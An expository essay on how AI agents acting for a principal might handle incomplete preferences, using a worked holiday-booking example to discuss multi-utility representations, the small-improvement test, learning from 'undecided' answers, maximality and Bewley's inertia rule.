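# Decision rules for AI agents acting for people with incomplete preferences

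## Preferences with gaps, and the example used throughout

An AI agent may book a trip, buy a washing machine, split a budget or negotiate a price for a person, called its principal. To choose well, the agent needs an account of what the principal wants, and the standard account is a ranking of all the options from best to worst. People often have no such ranking. A traveller who would take the cheaper of two identical flights may have no preference between a weekend of good food and a weekend of good buildings, even if one of them becomes ten euros cheaper. Decision theorists call preferences like hers incomplete. Her agent still has to book something or hand the choice back to her, and there is no agreement on which rule it should follow.

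Much of the work on AI systems assumes that people's preferences are complete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that a system serving one person is usually expected to satisfy that person's preferences as much as possible. The paper points out that common methods for learning those preferences, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its outputs), rely on the assumption that a reward or utility function models them well. That assumption implies a complete ranking of the options. The alternatives the paper lists include representations that score an option with several numbers instead of one, and the approach below is of this kind.

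### Completeness, and what a utility function records

The basic relation in decision theory is weak preference. A person weakly prefers A to B if she considers A at least as worth choosing as B. If she weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, she strictly prefers A to B, which is what people ordinarily mean by "prefers". If she weakly prefers each to the other, she is indifferent, meaning she judges them equally worth choosing.

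Completeness is the requirement that for any two options A and B, the person weakly prefers A to B or weakly prefers B to A (or both). It usually comes with transitivity: if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she weakly prefers A to C. A preference gap is a pair of options for which completeness fails. She prefers neither option, but she isn't indifferent between them. In everyday speech, "I'm indifferent" can mean either indifference or a preference gap, but an agent should treat the two differently.

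A utility function assigns each of a person's options a number, with higher numbers for options she prefers and equal numbers for options between which she is indifferent. For a finite list of options, such a function exists if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). Completeness is necessary because once two options have numbers, either one number is larger or the two are equal. Bales, Cohen and Handfield conclude in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that no assignment of single numbers can represent a gap. Standard decision theory therefore gives no guidance to a person whose preferences have gaps.

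### Mira's weekend

Suppose an agent has to book a weekend away for Mira. Lisbon is cheap and she would eat well there. Barcelona costs more, but it has the buildings she has wanted to see for years. Madrid is middling on both counts. The fourth offer is the Lisbon trip with a small voucher for dinner or museum tickets.

The agent works with two value models, which together make up its model set. A value model is a utility function that gives every option a number and might represent what the principal cares about. The first model, u1, puts most of the weight on price and food, and the second, u2, puts most of it on architecture.

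| Option | u1 (price and food) | u2 (architecture) |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10 | 2 |
| Lisbon with voucher | 11 | 3 |
| Barcelona | 2 | 10 |
| Madrid | 5 | 5 |

The agent treats Mira as preferring A to B exactly when every value model in the set ranks A higher, and as indifferent between them when every model gives them the same number. If one model ranks A higher and another ranks B higher, her preferences have a gap.

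Four options make six pairs, and Mira ranks only one of them. She prefers Lisbon with the voucher to Lisbon without it (11 to 10 under u1, 3 to 2 under u2). The other five pairs are gaps, because u1 and u2 order them differently. Barcelona scores lower than either version of Lisbon under u1 and higher under u2. Madrid scores higher than Barcelona under u1 (5 to 2) and lower under u2 (5 to 10). Madrid scores lower than Lisbon without the voucher under u1 (5 to 10) and higher under u2 (5 to 2). It still scores higher under u2 when the voucher is added, since that raises Lisbon's score only to 3.

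The numbers represent more than a ranking. Under u1, Madrid lies three eighths of the way from Barcelona to Lisbon. On the usual interpretation of utilities, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, this means that under u1, Madrid is exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/8 chance of Lisbon and a 5/8 chance of Barcelona, because 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 2 = 5. Only these relative distances have meaning, so multiplying every u1 number by 100 and adding 7 would not change the preferences that u1 represents. The 10 for Lisbon under u1 and the 10 for Barcelona under u2 therefore do not represent equal amounts of anything. The same arbitrariness is the standard reason why one cannot compare two people's utilities without further assumptions, and it applies just as much to two value models of one person.

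### The small-improvement test

A person may say she has no preference between two options either because she is indifferent or because her preferences have a gap. We can distinguish these cases with the small-improvement test, which involves making one option slightly better and asking her again.

Bales and his co-authors give a definition of equality that explains why the test works. Two things are equal in value if neither is better than the other and, in addition, everything better than one is better than the other, and everything worse than one is worse than the other. Equals are interchangeable in every further comparison. So if Lisbon and Barcelona were equally good for Mira, anything she prefers to Lisbon she would also have to prefer to Barcelona. Now run the test:

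1. Suppose Mira is indifferent between Lisbon and Barcelona.
2. She prefers Lisbon with the voucher to Lisbon.
3. Then she must prefer Lisbon with the voucher to Barcelona.

But she doesn't prefer the improved Lisbon to Barcelona, because it wins by 11 to 2 under u1 and still loses by 3 to 10 under u2. Step 2 holds under both models, so the supposition in step 1 must be false, and her preferences have a gap between Lisbon and Barcelona.

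In a real tie, by contrast, any slight improvement to one option makes Mira prefer it. If two airlines fly to Lisbon on the same evening at the same price, both versions of the trip score (10, 2). Adding the voucher to one raises its score to (11, 3), which is higher on both models, and Mira now prefers it.

Bales and colleagues give a more everyday example. Someone has no preference between going bowling and having a picnic, then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The higher fare makes the picnic slightly worse, yet many people still wouldn't prefer bowling, and it seems harsh to call them irrational for that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce presented a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known case is Joseph Raz's choice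 between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career is still not better than the musical one. Ruth Chang later gave the argument its name.

The improvement has to be small, and how small depends on the pair. Suppose Mira could collect more vouchers, each worth another point on both models. With seven, Lisbon would score (17, 9) and she would still have no preference between it and Barcelona. With nine, it would score (19, 11) and she would prefer it, so this gap is about eight vouchers wide. A fifth offer, Porto, at (9.5, 2.5), would have a narrower gap with Lisbon. The models disagree about the two, so Mira has no ranking of them, but a single voucher lifts Lisbon above Porto on both models. An agent that tried only one voucher would mistake this gap for a tie. A quarter of a voucher would have revealed the gap, because Lisbon would score (10.25, 2.25),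 still below Porto on the second model. If Mira still has no preference after the improvement, that is good evidence of a gap. If she prefers the improved offer, the pair may have been a tie or a gap narrower than the improvement.

Adding noise to a single utility function, as most methods of learning from human choices do, doesn't help either. In the most common of these models, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss as Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to an exponential of its utility, so the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities. Suppose Mira picks Lisbon and Barcelona equally often, and picks Lisbon with the voucher over Lisbon without it 99 times out of 100. The model must then give Lisbon and Barcelona equal utility, so it predicts that she will also pick Lisbon with the voucher over Barcelona 99 times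 out of 100. Someone with a gap in her preferences might well still pick each about half the time, and no noise level can fit that pattern.

### Many utility functions in place of one

The idea of representing a person by several utility functions is nearly as old as modern utility theory. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem made expected utility the standard account of rational choice under risk, conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always say which of two alternatives she prefers. They thought a theory was still possible without assuming that she can, using something like a many-dimensional utility, but they found this less satisfactory and did not develop it.

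Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single utility function but weakened what it has to do. If the person prefers A to B, then A gets the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Adding Mira's two models gives Lisbon 12, Lisbon with the voucher 14, Barcelona 12 and Madrid 10. These scores respect the one preference she has, but they also put Lisbon level with Barcelona and Lisbon with the voucher above Barcelona, and neither is true of her. If u2 counts double, the scores are 14, 17, 22 and 15, which respect her one preference equally well but put Barcelona first. Someone who had only the numbers could not tell which comparisons came from Mira and which came from the arithmetic. Aumann (1964), in a correction to the 1962 paper, reported that one of its theorems was false as stated, though it holds where a finite number of linear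 functions define the preferences, as two do for Mira.

The theorem that recovers everything came from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. A draft of the paper under a pen name, Manolo Sr. (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, sets it out in full. Its subject is preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. For two lotteries p and q and a set U of utility functions, the representation is

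p is weakly preferred to q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. In words, p is at least as good as q for the person exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

The conditions are mild and do not include completeness. Preferences must be transitive, and every option must be at least as good as itself. Preferences must also satisfy independence, so if Mira weakly prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion preserves that preference. Since she prefers Lisbon with the voucher to plain Lisbon, she also prefers an even chance of the voucher trip or Madrid to an even chance of plain Lisbon or Madrid. The models also score the first mixture higher, at (8, 4) against (7.5, 3.5). Preferences must be continuous, meaning that a weak preference that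 holds all the way along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit. Finally, the outcomes must form a compact metric space, as any finite list of holidays does.

If preferences meet these conditions, some set of utility functions represents them exactly, including their gaps. Conversely, applying the formula to any set of continuous utility functions gives preferences that meet the conditions. An agent that stores a model set therefore relies only on ordinary expected utility theory with one axiom removed.

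Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Rescaling any function in a set, or adding weighted averages of its functions, leaves the preferences unchanged. If A scores at least as high as B on both u1 and u2, it also does so on every weighted average of them. Mira's two models therefore represent the same preferences as the infinite set of all their averages, so the number of models in a set doesn't measure how torn she is.

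The theorem concerns weak preference. In the strict preference that follows from it, A is preferred to B if A scores at least as high on every model and higher on at least one. The rule above is slightly stricter, because it requires every model to rank A higher. The two differ only when some model gives both options the same score. For example, Lisbon with eight vouchers, at (18, 10), would tie with Barcelona under u2 and beat it under u1, so Mira would prefer it by the theorem's definition but not by the rule above. No model gives the same score to any two of her four actual options, so for those the definitions agree.

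### Whether rational preferences may have gaps

None of this settles whether Mira ought to have gaps. Many philosophers see nothing wrong with them. They hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not require her to have one about every pair. How convincing this is depends partly on the options. Being unable to compare two investment portfolios would be odd, but it is much less odd to have no view on whether teaching two more people to read is better than helping two more people to live to sixty. The second example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory. Bales and his co-authors add that there are infinitely many possible outcomes, that nobody can form preferences over every pair of them and keep those preferences consistent, and that a theory of rationality for finite creatures should not require the impossible.

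Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, support a weaker requirement that incomplete preferences be extendible, meaning that one could fill the gaps without breaking transitivity or any other rule. Mira's preferences meet this requirement. One could complete them with the order under u1 (Lisbon with voucher, Lisbon, Madrid, Barcelona) or the order under u2 (Barcelona, Madrid, Lisbon with voucher, Lisbon), and both keep the preference she already has.

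On the other hand, some economists deny that preferences have gaps. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, then preferences are automatically complete, because a person who has to take one of two trips will take one. This definition is coherent but poorly suited to an agent's purposes. An agent needs to know whether Mira went to Barcelona last spring because she preferred it or because she had to pick something before the fares went up, and it can't tell this from a record of the trip.

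The more ambitious case for completeness comes from language. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue that if two things are tall, or good, to any degree, then one is at least as tall, or as good, as the other, and that the same holds for every comparative expression. They hold that certain plainly valid inferences need this principle and that its failure would have absurd consequences. In a companion paper, they extend it to preference and choice. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to one set of these arguments, which starts from the premise that whatever is good is better than whatever is not good, and the dispute is still open.

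A related worry about the small-improvement test is that *better than* may be vague in the way *bald* is, with borderline cases where it is neither true nor false that one thing is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish true incomparability from such indeterminacy. Perhaps Lisbon is better for Mira than Barcelona, or worse, or equal, and it is unsettled which. Chang instead thinks that options like these stand in a fourth positive relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Mira may also have a preference that the agent hasn't discovered, but that is a gap in the agent's knowledge and raises separate problems.

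The objection from vagueness seems to me the hardest of these to answer as philosophy, but

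## What a set of value models stands for, and how an agent could learn it

Mira's table shows where her two value models agree and disagree, but not why there are two. There are three possible reasons, and the agent should choose its next step based on which one applies.

Mira may have a complete ranking that the agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent has seen two of her past bookings, and both u1 and u2 fit them. The models are then competing guesses about a single ranking. The agent can give each a probability, and more evidence will eventually rule one of them out. Statisticians often use "incomplete" in this sense. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026), for example, uses an online wine retailer's sales records, which show how each customer compares some pairs of wines, to infer the remaining comparisons. If Mira's ranking is merely unknown, the agent can ask her about it,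 and it should do so whenever the answer would help her more than the interruption would bother her.

She may have no ranking yet, but be about to form one. Then u1 and u2 represent two rankings she could end up with. A question from the agent will start her thinking rather than uncover an existing answer, and its wording may influence the result. An agent that opens with photographs of the Sagrada Família has probably pushed her towards u2. The agent does better to give her balanced information and some time.

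Or there may be no single ranking that is correct for Mira, however much she knows and however long she thinks. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025, revised 2026), the source of the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, is mainly about cases like this. Wang also gives the graver example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be, the choice would still have been hard. More information doesn't help in such cases, and if the agent asks Mira again, she will still say that she can't choose.

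One person can be in all three situations at once. Mira may have a firm preference about window seats that her agent has never learned, she may not yet have a view on which district to stay in, and there may be no correct way to rank food against architecture for her.

### Why there might be no correct ranking

Philosophers give different accounts of such cases, and each account assigns the value models a different role.

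Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose model Wang adopts, call two options incommensurable when a person may reasonably prefer either one to the other. They compare the permissible orderings to jurors inside one person's head. A model set fits this picture well. Each value model is a juror, and there is a preference wherever the jurors are unanimous. An agent that books either city for Mira then acts on a preference she could reasonably have had.

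Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow degrees, so that a pair comes closer to being ranked as more of the permissible orderings agree about it. An agent should be careful with this idea, because the result depends on how one counts the orderings. With only u1 and u2 in the set, the models split evenly on Lisbon against Madrid. Adding every weighted average of the two leaves Mira's preferences unchanged, but Lisbon now ranks higher in every model that gives u1 more than 3/8 of the weight. If the weights are evenly spread, that is 5/8 of the models.

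Ruth Chang argues that such options are on a par. Her argument starts with a Lisbon weekend that has so many faults that Barcelona is plainly better, then repairs the faults one at a time until it becomes the real Lisbon offer. Chang thinks that no single small repair can make two comparable options incomparable, so the real Lisbon must also be comparable with Barcelona. The small-improvement test shows that Lisbon is neither better than Barcelona, nor worse, nor equal, so she concludes that there must be a fourth way of being comparable. The weak point is the premise about small repairs, which resembles the claim that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

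A model set can't settle this dispute, because it would contain the same numbers whether Lisbon and Barcelona were on a par or incomparable. Chang thinks the difference matters to the person choosing, because someone who faces options on a par can commit to one and so gain a reason to choose it. An agent's booking is not such a commitment by Mira.

John Broome holds that "better" is vague. Each value model is then one acceptable way of making the word precise. On a common treatment of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Lisbon is better than Barcelona" is true on u1 and false on u2, so it is neither. But "one of the two is at least as good as the other" is true on both, so it is true. Completeness therefore still holds, although there is no fact about which trip is better. This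 makes little practical difference to an agent that has to book one, since neither trip is definitely worse.

The remaining view, called epistemicism, attributes all such hardness to ignorance. On this view, exactly one ranking is correct, but neither Mira nor her agent can find it. The agent would therefore have reason to weigh the models by how probable they are, as with an ordinary unknown ranking, but asking Mira wouldn't help. Wang names Paul Forrester as a recent defender of the view and rejects it without arguing against it.

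### Whether an agent can recognise a gap

Wang argues that current AI agents can't distinguish a preference gap from a preference or a tie, which he calls the Identification Problem. Whether an agent could resolve a gap it has found is a separate problem. Wang considers the two standard ways of pursuing several objectives at once.

One way is to take a weighted sum of the objectives and choose the option with the highest total. The sum is a utility function, so it can't represent a gap in preferences, and Wang is right about this case.

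The other way is to compute the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without losing something on another. Lisbon and Barcelona would both be on it, but so would many pairs that nobody finds hard to choose between. Wang's example is preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which are both on the front because the cake does better on the objective of having cake. The front also doesn't separate ties from gaps. If a shopper is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, neither bundle dominates the other, so both are on the front, just as they would be if she had a gap.

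Wang also rejects the shortcut of treating a choice as hard when the agent's probabilities for its actions are close to even. A tie or a lack of data can produce near-even probabilities just as well as a gap can.

A language model will readily describe a choice as hard, but Wang argues that it is predicting text and playing the part of a decision-maker, without weighing anything it cares about. He grants that a model could in theory learn to label the choices people find hard, but he doubts that anyone could collect the data. His doubt about the data is the serious objection. Whether the model deliberates matters less than he suggests, because an agent that reliably flagged the pairs Mira leaves unranked would be useful to her even if it had not deliberated about them.

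Wang's own proposal is an ensemble of several reward models within the agent, each a weighted sum with slightly different weights. The unanimity rule applies to them as it does to Mira's value models, so a choice counts as hard when they disagree. Small improvements usually don't resolve the disagreement, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Wang has not built it.

The ensemble is closer to a Pareto front than his argument suggests. Requiring every reward model to agree is the same as requiring dominance, except that each score is a weighted total of all the objectives instead of a single raw objective. This difference resolves the cake example. Suppose one trip scores 9 for food and 3 for buildings, while another scores 1 and 4. Both are on the Pareto front of the raw objectives. But if every model gives food between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight and the rest to buildings,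 every model scores the first trip higher, by 5.4 to 2.8 when food gets 40 per cent and by 6.6 to 2.2 when it gets 60.

The ensemble does worse with ties. The shopper's two bundles are equal only if two apples are worth exactly three oranges. Reward models that weigh fruit differently can't all satisfy that, so at most one of them will score the bundles equally, and the ensemble will classify the choice as hard. It can identify indifference only when the options are alike on every objective or all its models share the relevant exchange rate. An agent built this way would therefore mistake the shopper's indifference for a gap in their preferences.

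The more basic difficulty is that the models may disagree because the agent knows too little. If Mira's agent has seen only two bookings, an ensemble trained on them may well contain models like u1 and u2, and the agent will classify her choice as hard even if she has always loved buildings above all else. Wang anticipates a version of this worry when he distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, a family of methods that guard against not knowing the right weights. He says robust optimisation assumes that correct weights exist, while the ensemble assumes that they don't. But the numbers and the output can be identical in both cases, because the difference is in how the designer interprets the weights.

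The agent can watch how the set changes as it gathers evidence. If Mira has an unknown ranking, more evidence should shrink the set until the models agree about Lisbon and Barcelona. If she is still forming a ranking, the set should hold steady and then shift after she has thought about it. If no ranking is correct, the set should stop shrinking while the models still disagree. The same would happen if epistemicism were true, so watching the set cannot rule that view out. The method works only if Mira can answer "neither".

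### What forced answers conceal

Most preference data does not allow that answer. People see two options and have to pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what happens when a rational person with two utility functions has to answer such questions. They assume that she settles each trade-off by mixing the two functions, and that the mixing weight varies a little from one occasion to the next. Let t be the average weight on u1, and let s measure how steady the weight is. If option x leads option y by d1 on u1 and by d2 on u2, the chance that she picks x is approximately

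Φ( (t·d1 + (1 − t)·d2) / (τ·|d1 − d2|) ), with τ = √(t(1 − t)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is x's average lead. The denominator is the amount by which that lead varies, and it is large when the two functions pull in different directions. With t = 1/2 and s = 25, so that τ = 0.1, Mira would answer as follows.

| Pair | Lead on u1 | Lead on u2 | Chance of picking the first |
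|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon or Barcelona | 8 | −8 | 50% |
| Lisbon with voucher or Barcelona | 9 | −7 | 73% |
| Lisbon with voucher or Lisbon | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A learner that assumes one utility function has to treat Mira's reversals as errors, although they are not. An agent that treats her as error-prone has less reason to hand decisions back to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that alignment based on forced comparisons is flawed from the start.

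The table also gives some grounds for optimism, because Mira wavers only where her models conflict, and a single utility function with the same noise on every pair can't reproduce that. A learner that let the noise differ between pairs could in principle detect a gap from forced answers alone, which is more than Wang thinks choice behaviour can reveal. But it would need to ask the same questions many times, and it could wrongly detect a gap in someone who has a complete ranking but finds unlike things harder to compare.

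*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) uses simulations to measure how far forced comparisons can mislead a learner. The simulated person weighed five features of candidates for a scarce good, and the learner tried to recover those weights from her choices. When the reasons on each side nearly balanced, or when nothing important was at stake, she chose by coin toss, by her most important feature, or by which candidate was most like herself. Over 40 sets of true weights, the average error in the learned weights ranged from 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost only 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the value at stake on average, but 17 to 39 per cent in the worst case. Favouring candidates like oneself harmed decisions most, because it pushed the weights consistently in one direction.

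People seem able to say when they are torn. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three comparisons. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or admitting difficulty, in 18 of the 20.

### Learning from "both" and "undecided"

The agent can let Mira keep both options instead of forcing a choice. Benavoli and colleagues show that a learner can recover two utility functions from such answers. In their example, the options are points on a line, and a simulated person scores each on two hidden functions. When offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person keeps only 6.8, which scores higher on both functions (9.47 and 3.05, against 7.25 and 1.79 for 2.8). When offered 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because 5.2 scores slightly lower on the first function (9.1) but much higher on the second (8.88).

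The learner starts with a Gaussian process for each function, which is a probability distribution over curves that makes nearby points likely to have similar scores. It then updates on her choices using two rules. No option she keeps may score lower than another kept option on both functions, and every option she rejects must score lower on both than some option she keeps. After 100 choices among 60 points, the learned curves matched the hidden ones, apart from a stretching of the scale that preserves order.

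This result is encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The simulated person answered without error, the options varied along a single line, and the learner knew in advance that there were two functions. The stretching also limits what an agent can do with the result. An agent could learn from choices like these that Madrid lies between Barcelona and Lisbon on u1, but not that it lies three eighths of the way up. It would have to ask Mira about lotteries to learn that, and without that information it has no sound basis for averaging the models.

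Mira might also answer "both" because she has a single ranking but can't tell close options apart, a possibility Benavoli and colleagues point out. In the model in *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), a person can distinguish two alternatives only if they are at least a certain number of places apart in her ordering. To test for this, suppose Mira can notice only differences larger than some fixed amount. If she can't choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, Lisbon is at most that amount below Barcelona. Each improvement she notices raises Lisbon by more than that amount, so after two of them Lisbon must be noticeably better than Barcelona. Mira notices every voucher and still has no preference after seven, so an inability to tell close options apart can't explain her answer. The test is inconclusive if small differences are harder to notice between cities than within one.

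Letting her say "undecided" could make the learned weights much more accurate. Flanigan and Si measured the error in the weights on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. At one moderate level of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 for a learner that used undecided answers, 0.34 for one that discarded them, and 0.16 for one that received forced answers, even though the forced answers followed exactly the noise model it assumed. The best learner's error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which a real person might be willing to answer. Offering separate buttons for "torn" and "don't mind" barely improved the results.

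This eases Wang's doubt about data. He objects that ordinary people can't reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and that training them to do so would not scale. But Mira apparently doesn't need to make this distinction for the agent to learn her weights. When the agent needs to know whether she is torn or doesn't mind, it can mention a voucher and see whether that settles the matter. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "undecided" to save effort. Their learner also chose its questions to be as informative as possible.

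Their learner recovers a single set of weights, which could not represent gaps on its own, but it also uses a margin, and the two together amount to a model set. In their model, a person is torn when the difference between the weighted reasons on the two sides is less than a fixed fraction of their sum. If the fraction is a quarter, she chooses only when the reasons on one side are at least 5/3 as strong as those on the other. Suppose Mira gives u1 and u2 equal weight. Except where too little is at stake for her to care, the rule then gives her a preference exactly when one trip scores at least as high as the other on every mixture with between 3/8 and 5/8 of the weight on u1. Her gap between Lisbon and Barcelona would be about two vouchers wide, instead of eight. A version of the learner that also had to learn the margin was almost as fast, so in simulation at least, an agent can learn the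 size of a gap along with the weights.

Comparisons of single options can't reveal some priorities. Mira might care mainly that her weekends alternate between food and architecture, so her answer about the next trip would depend on the other trips. Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority is purely about the pattern across cases, no number of answers about single cases can reveal it. In one of their examples, a person cares almost entirely about equality and very slightly about her own family. Her answers reveal only the family preference, so the learner arrives at a rule that gives her relatives everything, which is close to the worst possible rule by her own standards. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly what their priorities are.

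### Written instructions against past choices

Asking people directly has its own problems, because what they write may be a poor guide to what they choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices as sources of information in an experiment with real money. American adults recruited online made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Then, with those choices still in view and at least a minute to write, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text in, leaving 267.

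For each person, they gave one Claude Opus 4.5 agent the written instructions and another the 13 earlier choices, then counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted correctly.

| What the agent had to go on | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
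| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over written instructions is statistically solid but small. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they came from the harder problems. People's instructions seem to do worse because of how people write them, since instructions that an AI wrote from the same choices did about as well as the choices themselves. The AI's instructions were also more than six times as long as people's own. The main results held when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, but the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than people's own.

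People couldn't tell which method suited them. When one of the two agents was more accurate and people had to choose which would act for them, 56 per cent chose the more accurate one, which is not reliably more than chance. Mira's agent therefore shouldn't rely on her opinion about whether to follow her instructions or her booking history.

The experiment used lotteries with small stakes, where everyone agrees that more money is better. A trip that trades food against architecture may be harder to describe and predict. The experiment also treats each new choice as the correct answer, although participants could not decline to choose. If someone in effect tosses a coin on some pairs, no agent can expect to match her on more than half of those. On the hard problems, the agent with past choices was right 69 per cent of the time. That is the best any agent could expect to do if participants had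 picked at random on 62 per cent of those problems, and it would require predicting all the rest correctly. Nobody knows how often they picked at random, though four of the five hard pairs in the first round came from an earlier study of stochastic choice, in which people answer the same question differently when asked it again.

One advantage of written instructions is that Mira can write "I can't choose between good food and good buildings", which she can't express through forced choices. This wouldn't have helped her in the experiment, because the agent had to pick a lottery anyway.

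## Dominance: ruling out what every value model counts as worse

At a minimum, an agent should not book Mira a trip when another available trip is better on every value model. It can follow this rule without knowing why its models disagree, because there is no reason to choose an offer that scores lower than another on both models.

To state the rule exactly, let A be the list of available options. An option y dominates an option x if u(y) ≥ u(x) for every value model u in the set and u(y) > u(x) for at least one. The agent may then choose anything in

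C(A) = {x in A : no y in A dominates x}.

This rule is usually called maximality, a name that comes from Peter Walley's work on decisions made with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues state it for that setting in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, where an option is ruled out if another has higher expected utility under every distribution. Benavoli and colleagues state it for several utility functions. Bales and colleagues find it very plausible that rationality requires people to follow at least this rule when they know what each option will bring. Decision theorists also use "dominance" for a comparison of how two acts turn out in each state of the world.

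For Mira, the rule removes only plain Lisbon, which scores (10, 2), because Lisbon with the voucher scores (11, 3). In each of the other five pairs, neither offer dominates the other, so three of the four offers remain. If the voucher offer sells out, plain Lisbon becomes permissible again, since no remaining offer dominates it.

The rule is convenient for an agent that has to sift many offers. It never eliminates every offer on a finite list, because a chain of offers that each dominate the next can't lead back to the first. The agent can also work in batches. If it discards the dominated offers on one website, adds the survivors to the offers on the next, and applies the rule again, it ends up with the same list as if it had compared everything at once. Benavoli and colleagues treat this property, path independence, as a minimal requirement of rational choice. For options without risk,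 the agent needs only each model's ranking, so it never has to compare a point on u1 with a point on u2.

### Stricter rules and the pull of the status quo

Maximality gives the agent no reason to book Barcelona rather than Madrid. A designer who finds that too permissive might let the agent act only if one option beats all the others on every model. This agent would never book against a concern of Mira's that the models include, but it would seldom book anything. It could choose between the two Lisbon offers if they were the only options, but it would have to stop if Barcelona or Madrid were also on the list.

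Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, proposes a rule between these two. In his theory, a person has a set of probability distributions and prefers one gamble to another if its expected value is higher on all of them. He also assumes inertia, meaning that she stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative. Suppose Mira already holds a ticket that she can exchange for free. If it is for Barcelona or Madrid, her agent keeps it, because no available alternative is better on both models. If it is for plain Lisbon, her agent should exchange it for the voucher version, but not for Barcelona. The voucher trip then becomes the status quo.

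Bewley defends inertia as compatible with rationality but not required by it. He says it would be equally rational to choose an option that is unranked against the present position. In his view, inertia also simplifies life, because a person who follows it changes her plans less often. It also protects her from losing money through cycles of trades. An agent acting for Mira has a further reason to follow it, since she may have arranged other things around the ticket she holds.

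Inertia can go wrong when choices interact. Suppose Mira holds the Madrid booking, at (5, 5), and two extras come up. A cooking class would raise u1 by 3 but lower u2 by 1, because it uses an afternoon of sightseeing. An expensive architecture tour would lower u1 by 1 and raise u2 by 3. An agent that considers each extra separately will reject both, since neither is better on both models. But if the effects are additive, taking both would bring the trip to (7, 7).

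Bewley proves that a plan can satisfy both maximality and inertia if the new alternatives are independent, and he notes that without some such condition there may be no such plan. Roughly, alternatives are independent if any opinion in the set about one can be combined with any opinion in the set about another. Mira's extras are not independent because the same two models score both of them, so her agent should compare whole itineraries.

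The agent should also think ahead about offers that may never come. In one of Bewley's examples, a person decides how much to borrow against an uncertain income and ignores the small chance that someone will offer her insurance. When the offer comes, buying insurance is not better on every probability she entertains, so she declines out of inertia. But she would have done better on all of those probabilities by borrowing slightly more at the start and planning to buy a little insurance if it was offered.

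### What the status quo is when waiting has effects

Inertia needs a status quo, which for Bewley is whatever the person was already planning to do. In the assistance game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, an assistant that does nothing leaves the person with the action she had chosen herself. But if a booking agent does nothing tonight, the person's options may change, because the hold on Barcelona may lapse and the fare to Lisbon may rise.

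Researchers who try to stop AI agents from causing side effects have faced the same problem. They penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, so they need a baseline to measure the change against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) sets out three candidate baselines.

One possible baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. But the world also changes by itself, and *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that this baseline can penalise an agent even for the movement of a clock's hands. Mira's agent would keep comparing offers with a Barcelona fare that expired at midnight.

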